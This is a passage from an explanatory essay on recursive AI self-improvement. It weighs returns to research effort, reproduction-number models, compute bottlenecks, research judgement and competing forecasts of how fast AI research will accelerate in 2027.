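When r is 0.7, total work must grow to 2.7 times its previous level for each doubling of quality. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling of quality takes longer than the last. When r is 2, total work only has to grow by 41%, so the larger workforce finishes each doubling sooner. The dividing line is therefore r = 1, as it was for the gain ratio k. In the top two rows, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible, so some limit that the formula leaves out would stop the process first.

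The assumption most favourable to acceleration is that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. But if experiments matter as much as labour and the compute for them is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%, and r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

### How large r might be

A rough way to estimate r is to divide the logarithmic growth rate of software quality by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. But the estimates they collected for software alone vary widely. The last column below shows the r each estimate implies if research effort triples every year.

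| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Part of training covered | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main training run, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Main training run, leading models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Main training run | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.1 |

How fast research effort is growing is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same software progress implies a lower r.

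Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. This would let the first systems that fully automate AI development produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute. Steady progress in farming and semiconductors has required ever more researchers, which makes such a loop seem less likely. But those industries lacked the feedback that automated AI research would have, since a better variety of wheat doesn't help to breed the next one.

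Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in terms a company could measure. They estimate that doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for progress to keep speeding itself up, which works out to about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

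They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, staff estimates of how much AI increased their output went from almost no increase to a fourfold one, which works out to about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). They consider the fourfold figure too high, so the true number is probably below 9%. On this calculation, the loop was too weak to keep speeding itself up, though it was getting stronger.

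That conclusion could easily change with a different value of r or newer data. If r is 2 instead of 1, the condition falls to about 8% per point, which the loop meets. The calculation also dates from September. In October, Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 12 times, compared with 4 in March. Taken at face value, that threefold rise would meet the 15% condition if the models had gained fewer than about eight points in between, or fewer than four if labour makes up only half of research effort. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, so comparing them can't settle the question.

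### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that carries over to a finished successor, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. If research effort rises in exact proportion to software quality and the full gain carries over, R equals r. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition.

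The fraction χ is a useful addition because it separates good ideas from ideas that reach the next model. Suppose agents propose twice as many improvements but the company can test only half of them. The agents are more productive, but the next model may be no better than it would have been. Human involvement doesn't necessarily make χ low, since people who review and adopt AI's work efficiently can pass on most of the gain.

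In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop has passed the threshold, and a loop can pass it well before anyone notices the acceleration. METR's doubling could occur with a loop either above or below the threshold.

R can also fall back below 1. σ may rise as researchers exhaust an approach. For example, a program that runs at half the speed its hardware permits can get only twice as fast, however good the agents that work on it. If σ rises in this way, a period of strong amplification ends by itself, unless someone finds a new approach with room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues allow for similar "growth spurts".

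Improvements may also spread between companies through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Either company's gains would fade if it were alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company that measures only its own loop could conclude that it is safely below the threshold when the industry is above it.

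### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026 Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Every step adds an assumption.

1. Overall progress has doubled, and AI is the main cause. Both parts come from METR's assessment, and both are uncertain.
2. Overall progress comes from training compute multiplied by software quality. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, so software has to supply the whole increase. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress must have tripled. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.
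3. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally and that the supply of compute for experiments has not sped up. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up ideas faster. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide the extra work. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times to cover this, and calls the figure very uncertain.

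The answer is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. Cotra is describing a researcher who gets ten days of work done in one day, which is more than a team of ten would usually manage, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

The calculation amplifies any error in its starting point. METR said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. If compute and software used to contribute equally, and labour and experiments count equally, those figures give very different results before the fourth step:

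| Overall speedup | Speedup in software progress | Speedup in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the third step. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but researchers also use compute to test their ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly work much faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute, because otherwise they would have to wait for results. Using Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

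With Greenblatt's weights, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone requires a labour speedup of 7.4 times. If Anthropic also raised its research compute to double the old trend, the required labour speedup would fall to 4.2 times. A loop that needs more chips every year can't run on software alone, because chips cost money and come from factories. This is true even if AI deserves credit for the extra chips because the company bought them after AI had made its researchers faster.

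Cotra's fourth step also counts against rapid compounding. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the speedup in labour has to keep rising to hold progress at double the old rate. A company progressing steadily at that doubled rate would therefore see a tenfold speedup in labour, so the speedup is little evidence about whether the pace will double again. Cotra expects better models to automate more of the work and the pace to double again as a result, and points out that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

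### Experiments need compute

Most ideas in AI research need testing, and tests use chips. If extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing better experiments, a fixed supply of chips slows self-improvement but need not stop it. If every idea needs its own large test, adding more or better AI researchers would do little to speed up research, because they would have to wait for chips.

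Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labour but no more compute, and the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises to |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 0 | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to cheaper chips by using many more of them per researcher, chips are a good substitute for people.

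The first version of the model counts raw research compute. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour can readily replace compute. The second version counts experiments close to the size of a leading model. These have become more expensive, even though each calculation is cheaper, because the models have grown so much. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

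In the first case, a software-only explosion depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the second, an explosion is very unlikely, because improvements would have to get easier to find as the software advances, and quickly enough for a fixed team of humans to produce an explosion unaided.

The data are too limited to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The result doesn't depend on the exact fraction, but it would be affected if the fraction changed over time, which it may well have. For the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company can run has stayed constant. A proper test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour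 and compute, which only the companies could do, and it would be expensive.

AI researchers might ease the compute bottleneck by getting better at predicting from small tests what will work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second version holds this skill constant. If it improves, one large experiment can replace many. Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT contest, is an encouraging example because it later helped to train much larger models, though people had to find out that it worked at that size.

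Another difficulty is that some improvements may help only in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software has advanced faster for large models than for small ones. If so, software progress might slow when training compute stops growing. But they also suggest the opposite explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because those were the models they planned to build.

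Companies can use the revenue from better models to buy more chips, but that feedback depends on factories, power stations and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

### Research judgement

If large experiments are scarce, it matters a lot who chooses them. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research project with a human researcher's. Claude Mythos Preview's choice won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that Claude's research judgement is improving along with its other abilities.

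Results are less encouraging when tests leave more to the AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra, who found weaknesses in judgement and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. However, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had earlier found that AI-generated research ideas compared well with human ones. In the NeurIPS experiment from the summer of 2026, agents coped with the engineering but also chose hypotheses badly.

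The difference may come from how much information the AI has. In the middle of a project, earlier experiments show what has failed and what looks promising, so choosing the next step is partly a matter of reading those results carefully. An agent that starts from a bare question has no results to read and must decide which hypothesis is worth testing, which is closer to what the head of a laboratory does.

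Weak judgement would matter less if agents could try every idea. They can do that with five-minute training runs, as Karpathy's agent did, but not with tests that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. When compute is scarce, agents with weak judgement make less progress because they waste some of it on poor experiments.

### Data and slow tests

Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may be progress in data, according to an argument by Beren Millidge that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Filtering the text in the main training run seems to bring a one-time gain. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are more promising, because AI systems could help write both the problems and the programs that check the answers. The self-training experiments give this some support, but R-Zero's questions got worse until most were unusable.

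A company has to train a successor model, test it and put it to work before the gain can feed into further research. Burtsev shows that this delay sets a limit that faster research can't overcome. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least about 23 months to double. With three-month cycles, the minimum is about 11 months. Cycles seem likely to get shorter, and a better scaffold or a faster kernel can come into use long before the next model does.

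Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written a few months before METR's assessment, that a model can also do well on every internal test and still disappoint its users. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. An agent that raises one score has a much easier job than a researcher who has to make dozens of changes work together.

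Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely, at least in the near term, to speed up in narrow, checkable work than across the board. They add that a narrow system trying to improve a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Progress could then spread quickly to work with little data and no automatic checker.

### What each side expects in 2027

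Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that some obstacle could appear. Cotra's extrapolation is similar. On this view, progress should speed up greatly again in 2027, with each model accelerating research more than the one before. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of the year and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end.

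The most detailed forecasts on this side are by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They ask when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their different methods give these dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
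| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. AI with that ability would meet most definitions of AGI.

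The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend heavily on METR's assessment or on data from one company. The full model also forecast poorly in August, when even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer for November. They acknowledge this but have not worked out why it was wrong. The model may also underestimate future acceleration, or it may have the mechanism wrong.

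METR's economists are less definite. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and give no date for one. Under their models, 2027 could bring either a burst of progress that tails off once AI has made the improvements it is good at, or one that continues. To tell which is happening, they would measure how much research effort each additional point of capability adds, and they have asked the companies to publish the data.

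Lambert expects AI to speed up AI research, but with diminishing returns. Agents will make research faster by taking over more of the engineering, then tuning settings and running minor experiments. But a researcher who gains a lot from four agents gains less from 40, and few people could think of 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. People will keep deciding who gets the chips, because no company is likely to let an AI use billions of dollars' worth of compute unsupervised. Lambert thinks AI could meet a common standard for AGI, the ability to replace most remote workers, without AI research accelerating out of control.

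If Lambert is right, 2027 should look busy and productive, but progress over several years should be closer to linear than exponential. Large teams of agents have already done better than his argument would suggest. The clearest example is OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the equations of fluid flow, though that problem had a checkable answer and Lambert's doubts are mainly about work without one. METR's doubling is harder to reconcile with linear progress, unless it turns out to be a one-time shift to a faster steady rate.

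A second assessment of Anthropic in late 2027 could distinguish between these views if it also tracked research compute. If staff reported a 30-fold speedup but overall progress was still about twice the old rate, harder ideas and scarce experiments would be offsetting nearly all of the extra work, as Lambert expects. If progress had reached four times the old rate while compute had grown no faster than before, Cotra's reading would be much harder to dispute.
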